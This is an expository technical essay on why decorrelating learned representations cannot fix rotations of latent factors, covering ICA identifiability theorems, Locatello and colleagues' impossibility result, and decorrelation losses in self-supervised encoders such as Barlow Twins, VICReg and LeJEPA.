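A linear mixture of ten factors has 100 unknown coefficients, but a ten-by-ten covariance matrix has only 55 distinct entries. This leaves 45 degrees of freedom undetermined, which correspond to the 45 angles that describe a rotation in ten dimensions.

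A correlation penalty can miss a rotation even when the factors have unequal variances, because the scale of a factor is arbitrary and an encoder can rescale its outputs to equal variance before it rotates them. Without that rescaling, if size had variance 4 and position variance 1, turning the pair by 45 degrees would produce a covariance of 1.5, which the penalty would register. Principal component analysis has the same limitation. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, describes it as imposing independence only up to the second order, meaning only on averages of products of two variables.

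### Two uniform factors turned by 45 degrees

A rotation that leaves the covariance unchanged may still show up in other statistics. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent factors, each uniform between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$, which gives them variance one. Turning them by an angle $\theta$ produces the coordinates

$$u=s_1\cos\theta-s_2\sin\theta,\qquad v=s_1\sin\theta+s_2\cos\theta.$$

At 45 degrees the product $uv$ equals $(s_1^2-s_2^2)/2$. Its average is zero, so $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated. The fourth power of each factor averages 9/5, and therefore

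$$\mathrm{Cov}(u^2,v^2)=\mathbb{E}[u^2v^2]-1=\frac{1}{4}\Big(\frac95-2+\frac95\Big)-1=-0.6.$$

The reason is visible in a plot, where the original pairs fill a square and the rotated pairs fill a diamond. At the right-hand tip of the diamond, $u$ is about 2.45 and $v$ must be zero, whereas $v$ can be anywhere between −2.45 and 2.45 when $u$ is zero. A large value of one coordinate forces a small value of the other. A correlation penalty cannot detect this relation, but it can be detected by a test of independence such as HSIC with a Gaussian kernel.

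The *excess kurtosis* of a variable gives the result for every angle. It is the average fourth power of the standardised variable, minus 3. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, lists it as −6/5 for a uniform variable and 0 for a Gaussian one. If the two factors have variance one and excess kurtosis $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u^2,v^2)=\frac{\sin^2 2\theta}{4}\,(\kappa_1+\kappa_2).$$

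For the uniform pair this is $-0.6\sin^2 2\theta$, which is zero only when the axes are back in place, perhaps swapped or reversed.

| Quantity | Uniform, not turned | Uniform, turned 30° | Uniform, turned 45° | Gaussian, any angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{Cov}(u,v)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\mathrm{Cov}(u,v^3)$ | 0 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| $\mathrm{Cov}(u^2,v^2)$ | 0 | −0.45 | −0.60 | 0 |

The middle row matters for penalties that rely on prediction, such as the adversarial one of De Plaen and colleagues. At 30 degrees, a nonlinear predictor can use $v$ to improve its estimate of $u$. At 45 degrees, the best estimate of $u$ is always zero, as it was for the points around a circle in the previous section. The penalty is therefore the same for the turned coordinates as for the true factors.

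With Gaussian factors, no statistic can reveal the rotation. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussian variables depends only on $s_1^2+s_2^2$, the squared distance from the origin, which a rotation does not change. The rotated pair therefore has the same distribution as the original.

A zero can appear in the bottom row even when the factors are not Gaussian. Forré gives an example that, scaled to variance one, is a factor with the values $-\sqrt3$, 0 and $\sqrt3$ and probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Its excess kurtosis is zero, so the squares of $u$ and $v$ remain uncorrelated at every angle. But at 45 degrees, $v$ must be zero when $u$ takes its largest value, and a more general test of independence would detect this dependence.

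Cardoso (2003) showed in *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis* that, for linear transformations of the data, the mutual information among the outputs is, up to a constant, the sum of a term for their correlation and a term for how far each output is from Gaussian. Whitening minimizes the correlation term. Only the rotation is then left to choose, and it affects only the non-Gaussianity term.

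### The 2019 claim of "maximal disentanglement"

The rotation argument contradicts a claim by Bai and Duan, whose extra network layer makes the encoder's means exactly uncorrelated. They state that zero correlation achieves "theoretically maximal disentanglement", and they prove a theorem to support it. The theorem is about a particular measure. For each coordinate $Z_k$ they hold that coordinate at a constant $c_k$ inside the decoder $f$, let the others vary, and compute

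$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(Z_k,\;f(Z_1,\dots,c_k,\dots,Z_d)\big).$$

They call disentanglement maximal when this covariance is zero for every coordinate and every pixel. For Gaussian coordinates, they show that this covariance is a sum over the other coordinates $Z_l$, and each term contains the factor $\mathrm{Cov}(Z_k,Z_l)$, so the sum is zero if all those factors are zero.

The measure does not depend on how $Z_k$ affects the image, because the decoder receives a constant in place of $Z_k$. The theorem also holds for any sufficiently smooth decoder, including one that first rotates its inputs by 45 degrees. With such a decoder, every coordinate might change both size and colour, and the measure would still be zero.

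Bai and Duan extend the theorem from Gaussian to elliptical distributions, whose density is constant on ellipses. This extension doesn't help, because if the coordinates of an elliptical distribution are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the ellipses are circles, and any rotation leaves the distribution unchanged and so can't be detected. For non-elliptical distributions, zero correlation does not guarantee that Bai and Duan's measure is zero. In the earlier example of a position $Z_1$, uniform on $[-1,1]$, and its square $Z_2$, a decoder that squares $Z_1$ has an output whose covariance with $Z_2$ is 0.089.

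Bai and Duan's evidence from images is separate from the theorem. On 86,366 pictures of chairs, their method separated the chair's rotation from its backrest height, while an ordinary variational autoencoder mixed them. They judged this by looking at generated images and acknowledged that such evaluation can be subjective. The result may be real, but zero correlation cannot explain it, since rotating the representation itself leaves it equally uncorrelated.

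### Independence is enough for linear mixtures

Full independence determines much more than zero correlation does when the data are a linear mixture of the factors, $x=As$, with an invertible matrix $A$. By Comon's theorem, if the factors are mutually independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, then any linear transformation of $x$ with independent outputs recovers the factors up to order and scale. The outputs only need to be pairwise independent.

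*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) presents the theorem as a restatement of an older one by Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich. They proved in the 1950s that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Comon's result follows because at most one factor is Gaussian, so two independent outputs can share at most that one. If they did share it, their covariance would be its variance times its two weights, which isn't zero, but independent outputs must have zero covariance. So no two outputs share a factor. Since there are as many outputs as factors and the transformation is invertible, each output contains exactly one factor.

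The three bits in the opening section's exclusive-or example are pairwise but not mutually independent. That cannot happen here, because exclusive-or is not a linear mixture. So for linear mixtures, a penalty that sums HSIC over pairs of coordinates would be enough in principle.

Non-Gaussian factors can still be recovered when several other factors are Gaussian. Forré's account includes a theorem, which goes back to work from the 1970s, about any two ways of writing the same data as a linear mixture of independent sources. If a column of one mixing matrix is not a multiple of any column of the other, its source must be Gaussian. Every non-Gaussian factor's column therefore appears in both matrices, up to scale, and only the Gaussian factors can rotate among themselves.

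How much less than independence would still suffice? Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, answer this for linear mixtures. Their condition is *pairwise mean independence*, which requires that knowing one source does not change the average of any other:

$$\mathbb{E}(s_i\mid s_j)=\mathbb{E}(s_i)\quad\text{for all } i\neq j.$$

This condition is weaker than independence and stronger than zero correlation. Two sources that share a fluctuating volume can satisfy it even though their sizes rise and fall together. Ribot and colleagues proved that it generally identifies the mixing matrix, and that identification generally fails if even one of these pairwise conditions is missing. Zero correlation falls well short of what identification requires. In their simulations, enforcing full independence sometimes made the estimates worse, while the weaker condition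 gave more stable recovery.

"Generally" excludes some simple cases. When they use fourth-order statistics, Ribot and colleagues require every source to have a different fourth cumulant, which equals the excess kurtosis when the variance is one. Two identical uniform factors violate this requirement. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives the diamond, whose coordinates are also pairwise mean independent, so mean independence can't distinguish the original factors from the rotated pair. Full independence still identifies the factors, by Comon's theorem.

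### Independence is not enough for nonlinear mixtures

Images are not linear mixtures of size, position and colour, and neural encoders are not linear. Once the encoder may be nonlinear, even mutual independence stops being a guarantee. Darmois gave a construction that shows why. Take two observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, each a mixture of the factors, and replace them by

$$y_1=P(X_1\le x_1),\qquad y_2=P(X_2\le x_2\mid X_1=x_1).$$

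The output $y_1$ is the rank of $x_1$ among all its possible values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The output $y_2$ is the rank of $x_2$ among only cases with the same $x_1$. Whatever $x_1$ is, $y_2$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so the two outputs are independent.

For a concrete case, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the observations be their sum and their difference. When the sum is at most 1, the construction gives

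$$y_1=\frac{(s_1+s_2)^2}{2},\qquad y_2=\frac{s_1}{s_1+s_2},$$

and a similar pair of formulas covers larger sums. The factors (0.2, 0.3) become (0.125, 0.4). Raising only the first factor to 0.6 gives (0.405, 0.667), so both outputs have moved. The mixture in this example is linear and the factors are uniform, which means that a linear method would have recovered them. The extra freedom of a nonlinear encoder is enough to lose the guarantee.

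Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen developed the argument for nonlinear mixtures in 1999. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the outcome absurd, since independence alone would allow any observed variable to be one of the independent components. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) concludes more generally that finding independent components and separating the sources are different tasks when the mixture is nonlinear.

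### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues, step by step

In Darmois's construction, one output depends on a single observation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, wanted alternatives in which every output depends on every factor. In the theorem from the opening section, they proved that for $d\ge2$ factors with a joint density $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$, infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ give $f(z)$ the same distribution as $z$, while $\partial f_i/\partial z_j\neq0$ almost everywhere for all $i$ and $j$.

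The proof hides a rotation inside a change of scale:

1. Replace each factor by its rank between 0 and 1, using its own cumulative distribution function. Call this map $g$. The results are independent and uniform.
2. Turn each uniform value into a standard Gaussian one with the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. Call this map $h$.
3. Multiply the vector of Gaussian values by an orthogonal matrix $A$ that has no zero entries. The values remain independent standard Gaussians, but each now depends on all the factors.
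4. Undo the second step and then the first, which restores the original distribution of each coordinate.

In one line,

$$f(z)=g^{-1}\Big(h^{-1}\big(A\,h(g(z))\big)\Big).$$

To obtain infinitely many such matrices, Locatello and colleagues choose a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5 and set $A=I-2ww^{\top}$, where $w$ is the vector of length one whose first entry is $\sqrt\alpha$ and whose other entries are all equal and positive. For two factors and $\alpha=0.1$ this gives

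$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\-0.6&-0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose both factors are uniform between 0 and 1. The pair (0.50, 0.50) corresponds to the Gaussian values (0, 0), and the procedure leaves it unchanged. If the first factor rises to 0.84, the Gaussian values become (1, 0), which the matrix maps to (0.8, −0.6). The final pair is (0.79, 0.27), so changing one factor has changed both coordinates.

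A 45-degree rotation of uniform factors can be detected from the covariance of their squares. This construction can't, because it rotates the variables when they are Gaussian. Total correlation, HSIC and every other function of the coordinates' distribution have the same values for $z$ and $f(z)$.

One process generates images from $z$, and another generates the same images, with the same probabilities, from $f(z)$. A method that receives only images cannot distinguish the two processes. Any representation that is disentangled with respect to $z$ is entangled with respect to $f(z)$, so the method must fail for at least one process. The proof covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones.

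*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a later summary by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), sets out the limits of the theorem. The theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary datasets, even with infinitely many images, but it does not account for structure that real data may have. A model's biases and a dataset's structure may together lead training to the true factors $z$ instead of $f(z)$, for example because $f(z)$ needs a much more complicated decoder. Any such preference must come from the architecture, the optimiser or the data, since an independence penalty has the same value for both. Whether common architectures have a useful preference is an empirical question, and in its benchmark experiments the group found no way to recognise the good training runs without labels.

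### Time structure

Everything so far treats the data as a shuffled collection. If the observations have an order, covariances alone can fix the rotation of a linear mixture, provided that they include covariances between different times. Let two independent factors have variance one, and let each correlate with its own previous value, one at 0.9 and the other at 0.3. After a rotation by $\theta$, the ordinary covariance of $u$ and $v$ is zero, but the covariance between $u$ now and $v$ one step later is

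$$\mathrm{Cov}(u_t,v_{t+1})=\sin\theta\cos\theta\,(0.9-0.3)=0.3\sin2\theta.$$

After a rotation of 45 degrees, the lagged covariance between the two coordinates is 0.3. Ordinary whitening makes the covariance matrix the identity, which no rotation changes. The lagged covariance matrix has unequal diagonal entries, 0.9 and 0.3, so it is diagonal only when the coordinates line up with the true axes, in either order.

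This works for Gaussian factors too, because the calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. It fails if both factors have the same lag correlation. Practical methods therefore decorrelate at several lags together, since factors with the same correlation at one lag may differ at another. A penalty on lagged covariances would succeed in linear problems where XCov cannot.

This remedy also fails for nonlinear mixtures. Let the outputs be $s_1$ and $s_2+s_1^2$, where reversing the sign of $s_1$ at every time step leaves the distribution of the process unchanged. The transformation is invertible and the outputs have zero covariance at every lag, but the second output depends on both factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that temporal structure can identify the factors behind a general nonlinear mixture. The methods involved model how each factor's distribution depends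 on its past, which requires information beyond covariances.

### Auxiliary variables

An observed variable such as a class label or a machine's operating state can serve the same purpose as time. Suppose two independent Gaussian factors have variances 1.5 and 0.5 in one state and 0.5 and 1.5 in another, equally common state, so that each has variance 1 over the pooled data. After a 45-degree rotation, their covariance is 0.5 in the first state and −0.5 in the second, and these cancel when the data are pooled. A correlation penalty would detect the rotation if computed separately for each state, but not if computed on mixed batches.

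Theorems for nonlinear mixtures use a stricter version of the same mechanism. For a spurious solution to exist, the same transformation must preserve independence for every value of the auxiliary variable. If the factors' distributions change enough across these values, only trivial transformations can do this.

*MOSAIC* (Fan, Elhendawy and colleagues, 2026) applies this to scientific time series. It trains a variational autoencoder with a separate model of how each latent variable changes over time, given a known state such as whether an RNA molecule is folded. Under the paper's assumptions, the temporal variation identifies the latent variables up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each. The method needs labels for the state but not for the factors.

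### Limits on the decoder

Another way to exclude spurious solutions is to forbid the decoders they require. Suppose two independent, uniform factors fill a square, and we rotate each point in a disc inside the square around the disc's centre, by an angle that shrinks smoothly to zero at the rim. This preserves area, so the points still fill the square evenly and the new coordinates are also independent, but inside the disc each coordinate depends on both factors. A decoder for these coordinates has to undo the rotation, and a sufficiently rigid class of decoders contains no function that does so.

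Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, worked out how rigid the function class must be. The table assumes that the factors are independent and that at most one is Gaussian, and it omits some smoothness conditions.

| What the decoder must preserve | Are the factors identifiable? |
|---|---|
| Small distances (local isometry) | Yes, by earlier work |
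| Angles (conformal map) | Yes |
| Right angles between the effects of different factors | Proved only in a weaker, local sense |
| Volume | No |
| Nothing | No |

The mechanism is clearest with local isometry. If two decoders both preserve small distances and produce the same images, the transformation from one set of coordinates to the other also preserves small distances. In ordinary space, only rotations, reflections and shifts do that. This reduces the nonlinear problem to a linear one. Comon's theorem then resolves the remaining rotation, but it requires independence. With only a correlation penalty, a distance-preserving decoder would still allow every rotation.

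Real decoders may come close to some of these conditions. For example, images of a white disc with slightly blurred edges can be described by two position coordinates and a radius. Moving a large disc by one pixel changes the image more than moving a small one, so the decoder does not preserve distances. But the effect of increasing the radius by one pixel grows with the disc's size in the same proportion, and changing each of the three coordinates alters the image in a direction at right angles to the other two. The decoder is therefore approximately conformal once the radius is rescaled by a constant.

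Buchholz and colleagues note that several studies found that ordinary training of a variational autoencoder (VAE) already pushes the decoder towards satisfying the condition on right angles. When a VAE with a correlation penalty separates some factors, the separation may therefore result from the VAE itself rather than the penalty.

*Additivity* requires the decoder to be a sum of functions, each of a single coordinate. This can rule out rotations even for Gaussian factors. For example, if one of the observed variables is $s_1^2$, then in coordinates $u$ and $v$ rotated by 45 degrees it becomes $(u^2+v^2)/2+uv$, and the product $uv$ cannot be written as a function of $u$ plus a function of $v$. The decoder must be nonlinear, since a linear decoder is additive in any coordinates.

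Fan and colleagues use an additive decoder for a different purpose, after identifying the latent variables from the time structure. They freeze the encoder and fit the decoder with a penalty that concentrates each latent variable's influence on a few observed quantities. In the RNA data, 28 quantities describe the 14 building blocks of a hairpin-shaped molecule. The latent variable most closely associated with folding mainly influenced the flexible loop at the tip, whereas with a comparison method its influence spread over the whole molecule. Fan and colleagues proved that, when the latent variables are independent, the best additive fit recovers each variable's average separate effect even if the true mapping is not additive.

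Under *sparsity*, each observed variable depends on only a few factors. Suppose three instruments measure $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_1+s_2$. In the true coordinates, two of the six possible dependencies are absent. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees leaves only one absent, and rotating them by an angle that isn't a multiple of 45 degrees leaves none. Choosing the coordinates with the fewest dependencies therefore recovers the axes, again without assuming that the factors are non-Gaussian. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) develops a sparsity condition for nonlinear mixtures and extends it to linear mixtures of Gaussian sources, where rotations had made recovery seem impossible.

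## Decorrelating a nonlinear projection, in signal separation and image encoders

Pairwise independence is enough to recover the factors of a linear mixture, but a correlation penalty alone produces only zero covariance. Passing the representation through a nonlinear network before applying the penalty can bring it closer to pairwise independence, because two variables with zero covariance may still have nonlinear functions that covary. Many image encoders are already trained this way, although their designers chose the setup for a different reason.

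### Two views of one image

*Self-supervised* encoders learn from images without class labels. The kind discussed here learns from two altered copies, or *views*, of each image, made for instance by flipping one, blurring the other and shifting the colours of both. The same network encodes both views, and training pulls the two outputs together. The outputs would match perfectly if the network produced the same output for every image, so the loss needs something else to prevent this collapse.

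Jure Zbontar and colleagues used a correlation term for this purpose and named their method after Horace Barlow. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, over a batch, between coordinate $i$ of the first view's output and coordinate $j$ of the second view's. The loss in *Barlow Twins* (2021) pushes this table towards the identity matrix:

$$\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2.$$

The left-hand sum is small when each coordinate correlates strongly with itself across the two views, so a constant coordinate cannot make it small. Minimizing the right-hand sum reduces redundancy between different coordinates.

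Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and Yann LeCun separated these jobs into three terms. If $z_n$ and $z_n'$ are the outputs for the two views of image $n$, and each has $D$ coordinates, the loss in *VICReg* (2021) is

$$\frac{\lambda}{ND}\sum_n\lVert z_n-z_n'\rVert^2+\mu\,[v(Z)+v(Z')]+\nu\,[c(Z)+c(Z')],$$

$$v(Z)=\frac1D\sum_j\max\Big(0,\,1-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_j)}\Big),\qquad c(Z)=\frac1D\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j)^2.$$

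The variance term $v$ keeps every coordinate's standard deviation from falling below one. The covariance term $c$ differs from DeCov only in scale. Neither method is designed to recover factors, and *Normative Networks for Source Separation via Local Plasticity and Dendritic Computation* (2026) notes that they address a different problem from source separation.

Both losses act on the output of a second network, the *projector*, which typically turns the encoder's 2,048 output numbers into 8,192. Users discard the projector after training and keep the encoder, so it isn't obvious how decorrelating the projector's output affects the encoder's output.

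### From covariance to HSIC

In *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations*, Mialon, Balestriero and LeCun (2022) use two lemmas to derive this effect for projectors with random weights that are never trained.

The first lemma concerns a nonlinear function $g$ that turns a single number into $L$ numbers. Apply $g$ separately to each coordinate $x_i$ of the representation, and define the similarity of two examples as the inner product of their $g$ values. HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence, is then exactly the sum of squared covariances between the two sets of outputs:

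$$\mathrm{HSIC}(x_i,x_j)=\big\lVert\mathrm{Cov}\big(g(x_i),g(x_j)\big)\big\rVert_F^2 .$$

An ordinary correlation penalty cannot distinguish the two uniform factors from the same pair turned by 45 degrees. The covariances of the two pairs differ, however, after each variable passes through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The covariance is then −1/24, or about −0.042, for the turned pair and remains zero for the original pair.

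A single ReLU misses other relations. A kernel such as the Gaussian detects them all, but approximating it takes many different nonlinear functions. Mialon and colleagues obtain these functions by randomising the shift and scale that a normalisation layer applies before each ReLU, which moves the bend in the function each time. They note that the variance term is still needed to prevent collapse.

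The second lemma concerns a random linear layer. If the layer is wide, the weight vectors belonging to different inputs are nearly orthogonal, because their inner products shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt P$ for $P$ outputs. If they are exactly orthogonal and have length one, the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix is the same before and after the layer. For inputs of equal variance, lowering the covariances at the output therefore lowers them at the input, which only decorrelates the inputs.

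The theorem combines the lemmas for a network that alternates random linear layers with nonlinearities. Decorrelating the final outputs makes the inputs of the last nonlinearity pairwise independent. Mialon and colleagues then use Comon's theorem to extend this independence to the inputs of the linear layer beneath, and repeat the argument for each earlier layer until they reach the representation.

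The backward argument is weakest where it passes through the linear layer. When the factors are not Gaussian and every unit receives all of them, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem rules out pairwise independence among the units, so the argument's starting condition cannot be met. The theorem that rests on this argument is better read as describing the direction in which the penalty pushes the units than as guaranteeing that they become independent.

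If the first layer's weights are independent Gaussian draws, the penalty averaged over those draws is also the same for the true factors as for any rotation of them, because rotating the representation doesn't change the distribution of the weighted sums. Mialon and colleagues drew weights from a uniform distribution, which lacks this symmetry and so can favour some axes over others. But with 2,048 coordinates, sums with uniform weights behave almost like sums with Gaussian weights, so the preference should be weak.

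The proof does not cover Barlow Twins and VICReg as used in practice, because both train the projector along with the encoder. The lemmas assume a fixed $g$, so only a change in the representation can lower the covariances. A trainable projector can also lower them, for instance by learning to whiten its inputs, while the components of the representation stay as dependent as before. Mialon and colleagues conjecture that learned projectors stay close to their random starting weights, because training adjusts them mainly to make the two views agree.

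### Separating mixed signals

Their tests on signal separation use no paired views, so they come closer to isolating the penalty's effect. The encoder is a single matrix applied to whitened mixtures. Its output goes through a random projector with new weights at every training step, and the loss pushes the covariance matrix of the projector's outputs towards the identity. One dataset mixes six synthetic signals, two of them noise, and the other mixes three audio signals, one of them noise. The score is the correlation between the true and recovered signals.

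| Method | Linear, synthetic | Linear, audio | Post-nonlinear, synthetic | Post-nonlinear, audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitening alone | 0.8074 | 0.9876 | 0.7981 | 0.9046 |
| FastICA | 0.9998 | 1.0 | 0.8311 | 0.8989 |
| Anica | 0.9987 | 0.9996 | 0.9794 | 0.9929 |
| Penalty after random projector | 0.9986 | 0.9936 | 0.8465 | 0.8706 |

FastICA, a standard algorithm, whitens the data and then looks for the rotation whose outputs are least Gaussian. Anica aims for mutually independent outputs by training a second network to distinguish the encoder's outputs from a copy in which each coordinate is shuffled separately across samples, while training the encoder to make the two indistinguishable.

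On the synthetic linear mixtures, the penalty closes almost the whole gap between whitening and FastICA. This is the clearest evidence that decorrelating a nonlinear projection can do what decorrelating the representation cannot. The audio mixtures are a weaker test because whitening alone reaches 0.9876.

However, the result also depended partly on model selection. Mialon and colleagues tried several settings and kept the model whose outputs had the lowest dHSIC, an extension of HSIC that measures mutual independence. This selection requires no knowledge of the true signals, but it relies on a direct test of independence, which is practical for six outputs and not for 2,048.

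In a *post-nonlinear* mixture, each linear mixture passes through its own nonlinear function, such as the distortion a microphone might add. Mutual independence still identifies the sources in this setting, but pairwise independence may not. The encoder was now a three-layer network. In the first runs it lost information, and its outputs seemed mutually independent but barely resembled the sources. Mialon and colleagues then added a decoder that had to reconstruct the mixtures. With the decoder, the method still reached only 0.8465 on the synthetic data, slightly above FastICA, which is not designed for such mixtures. On the audio data it did worse than whitening.

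They attribute the failure to the gap between pairwise and mutual independence. A nonlinear encoder, unlike a linear one, can produce outputs that are pairwise but not mutually independent, as in the exclusive-or example. They add that the projector's outputs can't be completely decorrelated because each one depends on all of the representation's coordinates. This explanation fits the theory, but the reported results are correlations with the sources, which don't establish that the failed representations were pairwise independent.

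In the same experiments, when Mialon and colleagues trained the projector on the covariance loss, the method failed to recover independent sources even from linear mixtures.

### Dependence inside ImageNet encoders

The photographs in ImageNet have no recorded factors of variation, but one can still measure how dependent an encoder's outputs are on one another. Mialon and colleagues trained the same architecture for 100 epochs with several methods, including SimCLR, which pushes the outputs for different images apart, DINO, which trains one copy of the network to match a slowly changing second copy, and supervised learning from class labels.

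| Method | Correlation penalty | Mean HSIC | Pairs passing an independence test | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | yes | 0.30 | 38% | 67.8% |
| VICReg | yes | 0.39 | 34% | 68.4% |
| SimCLR | no | 0.40 | 36% | 67.7% |
| DINO | no | 0.38 | 35% | 70.4% |
| Supervised | no | 0.20 | 33% | 78.1% |

The differences between methods with and without the penalty are small. VICReg is level with SimCLR and DINO on both measures, and the supervised network has the lowest mean HSIC but also the smallest share of pairs that pass. The two measures can rank networks differently because a network may have many weakly dependent pairs that all narrowly fail.

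The share of independent pairs implied by the 38% pass rate depends on how strict the test is. The paper gives the significance level as 0.5, at which half of all truly independent pairs would fail by chance. If every dependent pair also fails, about three quarters of the pairs could be independent. If 0.5 is a misprint for the customary 0.05, that share is about 40%.

HSIC requires too much computation to measure across all 2,048 coordinates at once, so the measurements use ten at a time. Ten coordinates form 45 of the about 2.1 million pairs in the representation, and the five-point difference between Barlow Twins and the supervised network amounts to roughly two pairs in each group of 45. Averaging over several groups can give a fair estimate of typical pairwise dependence, but it cannot detect a coordinate that twenty others jointly determine. dHSIC, measured on ten coordinates, fell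 early in training and then stopped improving for every method.

Varying the projector tests the theorem more directly, and the results are mixed. Widening a learned projector from 512 to 8,192 units lowered mean HSIC from 0.42 to 0.31, consistent with the theory. Raising the covariance term's weight from 2 to 12 produced no trend, and HSIC varied between 0.28 and 0.42. Among random projectors resampled during training, a single nonlinear layer gave 0.06, but two layers gave 0.63 and three gave 0.56, both worse than the 0.48 obtained with no projector. The theorem predicts no such harm from depth. A linear random projector of 8,192 units reached 0.14, even though the lemma for linear layers guarantees only decorrelation.

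Low dependence did not make an encoder useful. A random single-layer projector had an HSIC of 0.06 but led to 50.9% accuracy, while a learned three-layer projector had an HSIC of 0.30 and led to 68.4%.

### Scores against known factors

*An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) tested such encoders on images with recorded factors. These encoders need about 1,000 coordinates to train well, and the usual scores become unreliable at that size. The FactorVAE score can be too high. An untrained network with 1,000 random outputs scored 61.4% on dSprites, the 2D Shapes images of the opening section, which is close to many trained VAEs with ten coordinates. MIG is too low, because with so many coordinates, the most informative one about a factor rarely carries much more information than the second.

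The study therefore introduced a score called MED, which follows the DCI disentanglement formula but measures importance with mutual information instead of a trained predictor. In each table cell, the first number is the score of the full representation, and the second is the score of the two or three best coordinates per factor, chosen using the labels. The VAE has ten coordinates for the first number and 1,000 for the second. All scores are out of 100.

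| Method | Correlation penalty | dSprites | Shapes3D | Cars3D | SmallNORB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | yes | 6.0 / 21.7 | 6.4 / 20.0 | 5.6 / 23.8 | 6.1 / 24.5 |
| SimSiam | no | 26.5 / 39.1 | 12.3 / 30.0 | 10.4 / 32.7 | 10.7 / 28.4 |
| BYOL | no | 31.3 / 53.7 | 6.0 / 19.7 | 9.7 / 31.8 | 7.7 / 25.7 |
| DIP-VAE-I | yes | 18.8 / 7.0 | 43.5 / 16.2 | 19.4 / 24.6 | 24.5 / 20.9 |

Like Barlow Twins, SimSiam and BYOL train on paired views, but they avoid collapse without a correlation penalty, by adding a small prediction network to one branch and blocking the gradient through the other. SimSiam scores higher than Barlow Twins on every dataset, whether the score uses all the coordinates or only the best ones. This makes it hard to credit the penalty with whatever separation these encoders achieve, though it doesn't prove that the penalty does harm, because the methods differ in other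 ways too.

The study concludes that a well-disentangled subset exists inside the larger representation. Selecting that subset required knowing the true factors, and the best of 1,000 coordinates will look better than average through selection alone. The comparison with VAEs of equal width partly reduces this concern, because SimSiam's subset scores higher than the VAEs' subsets on all four datasets.

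### From covariance to the whole distribution

Several successors constrain more than the covariance. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) extends Barlow Twins to reduce redundancy among more than two coordinates. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) adds a term to VICReg that pushes the lengths of the output vectors towards those of vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) goes furthest, requiring the whole distribution to be a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. It gives the example of points arranged in an X, where the second coordinate always equals the first or its negative. Each coordinate is Gaussian and the covariance matrix is the identity, so VICReg's variance and covariance terms do not penalise the X. The paper also proves that matching any finite number of moments (averages of powers) does not determine a distribution. Its regulariser,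 SIGReg, projects the batch onto random directions and compares each one-dimensional projection with a Gaussian, which soon reveals that the X is not a standard Gaussian.

The Gaussian was chosen because it minimises the worst-case error over unknown later tasks. It is the least helpful target for separating factors, because rotating a standard Gaussian leaves its distribution unchanged, so matching it cannot identify which rotation separates them.

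The constraint is also weaker in practice than in theory. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) constructed batches of 256 vectors with 64 coordinates that varied in only 32 dimensions, and SIGReg accepted 90% of the batches as Gaussian. Using more random directions did not help, but using larger batches did. Das and Chaudhari then built a stricter regulariser with a separate term for independence between a vector's length and its direction. It reached 80.0% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet and 81.0% without the independence term, so, as with the random projectors, more independence did not improve the encoder.

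### What the paired views contribute

Paired views are side information, because whoever chooses the alterations decides which properties should stay the same between the two copies.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, make it possible to separate the two influences. They assume independent standard Gaussian factors $z$ and a second view in which each factor has drifted slightly:

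$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. An unknown nonlinear process turns factors into observations. They prove that if the encoder's outputs are white and the two views agree as closely as possible, the outputs equal $Qz$ for some orthogonal matrix $Q$. Training has then undone all the nonlinear mixing and left only a rotation. Although the theorem is about LeJEPA, its proof needs just the white covariance, so it applies to an ideal VICReg as well.

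This is because nonlinear functions of a factor correlate less across the drifting views than the factor itself does. If $\rho=0.9$, a factor correlates with itself across views at 0.9, its standardised square at only 0.81, and its cubic counterpart at 0.73. A correlation penalty alone would allow a factor and its square as two outputs, but the paired views make a second factor a better choice than the square.

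This depends on the factors drifting at similar rates. If the second factor's correlation across views were only 0.3, the square of the first factor would correlate more strongly across views, and the optimal encoder would drop the second factor.

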